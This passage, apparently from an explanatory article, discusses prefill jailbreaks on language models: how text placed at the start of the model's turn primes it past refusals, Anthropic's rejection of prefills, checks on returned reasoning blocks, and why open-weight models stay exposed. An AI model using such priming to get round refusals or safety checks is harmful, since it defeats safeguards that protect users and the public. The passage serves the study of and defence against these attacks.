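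Anthropic's guide explains the decision by saying that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it lists getting around unnecessary refusals as a former use of prefills and says clear prompting should now be enough because Claude has become better at judging when to refuse. Safety may have played a part in the decision, but the guide doesn't show that it did.

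The rule stops ordinary prefill attacks on these models completely, because the model never receives the text. For developers who want Claude to resume an interrupted answer, the guide recommends quoting the end of that answer in the user's message. Deng and colleagues' comparison suggests that agreeable words work less well in the user's turn than at the start of the model's turn, even though the model still reads them before it answers. An opening in the user's turn comes before the template tokens, so the model still has its usual chance to refuse. Priming seems to depend on the model continuing an answer that has already begun, not just on its reading agreeable words.

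Anthropic also limits what callers can send back as the model's earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, each block of reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5 records which model produced it, and the software checks whether anything before the block has changed. If it has, newer accounts get an error by default. Anthropic doesn't present this as a defence against jailbreaks, but it could still affect them, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of a model's reasoning can determine whether the model refuses.

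Rejecting prefills shouldn't affect attacks that work through the user's message, but Claude Opus 5.5 also has classifiers for its most sensitive subjects. The rule also limits outside research. The earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 relied on writing in the model's turn, so outside researchers can't repeat them on newer Claude models through the public interface. This makes it hard for them to check whether those models still continue harmful text once it has begun.

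None of these limits apply to people who download a model's weights and run it themselves. They control all the text that the model continues, including its own turn, and they decide whether to run a detector. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is realistic only where the operator controls the software around the model. For open models, resistance to prefills has to come from the weights, and anyone who retrains them can remove it.
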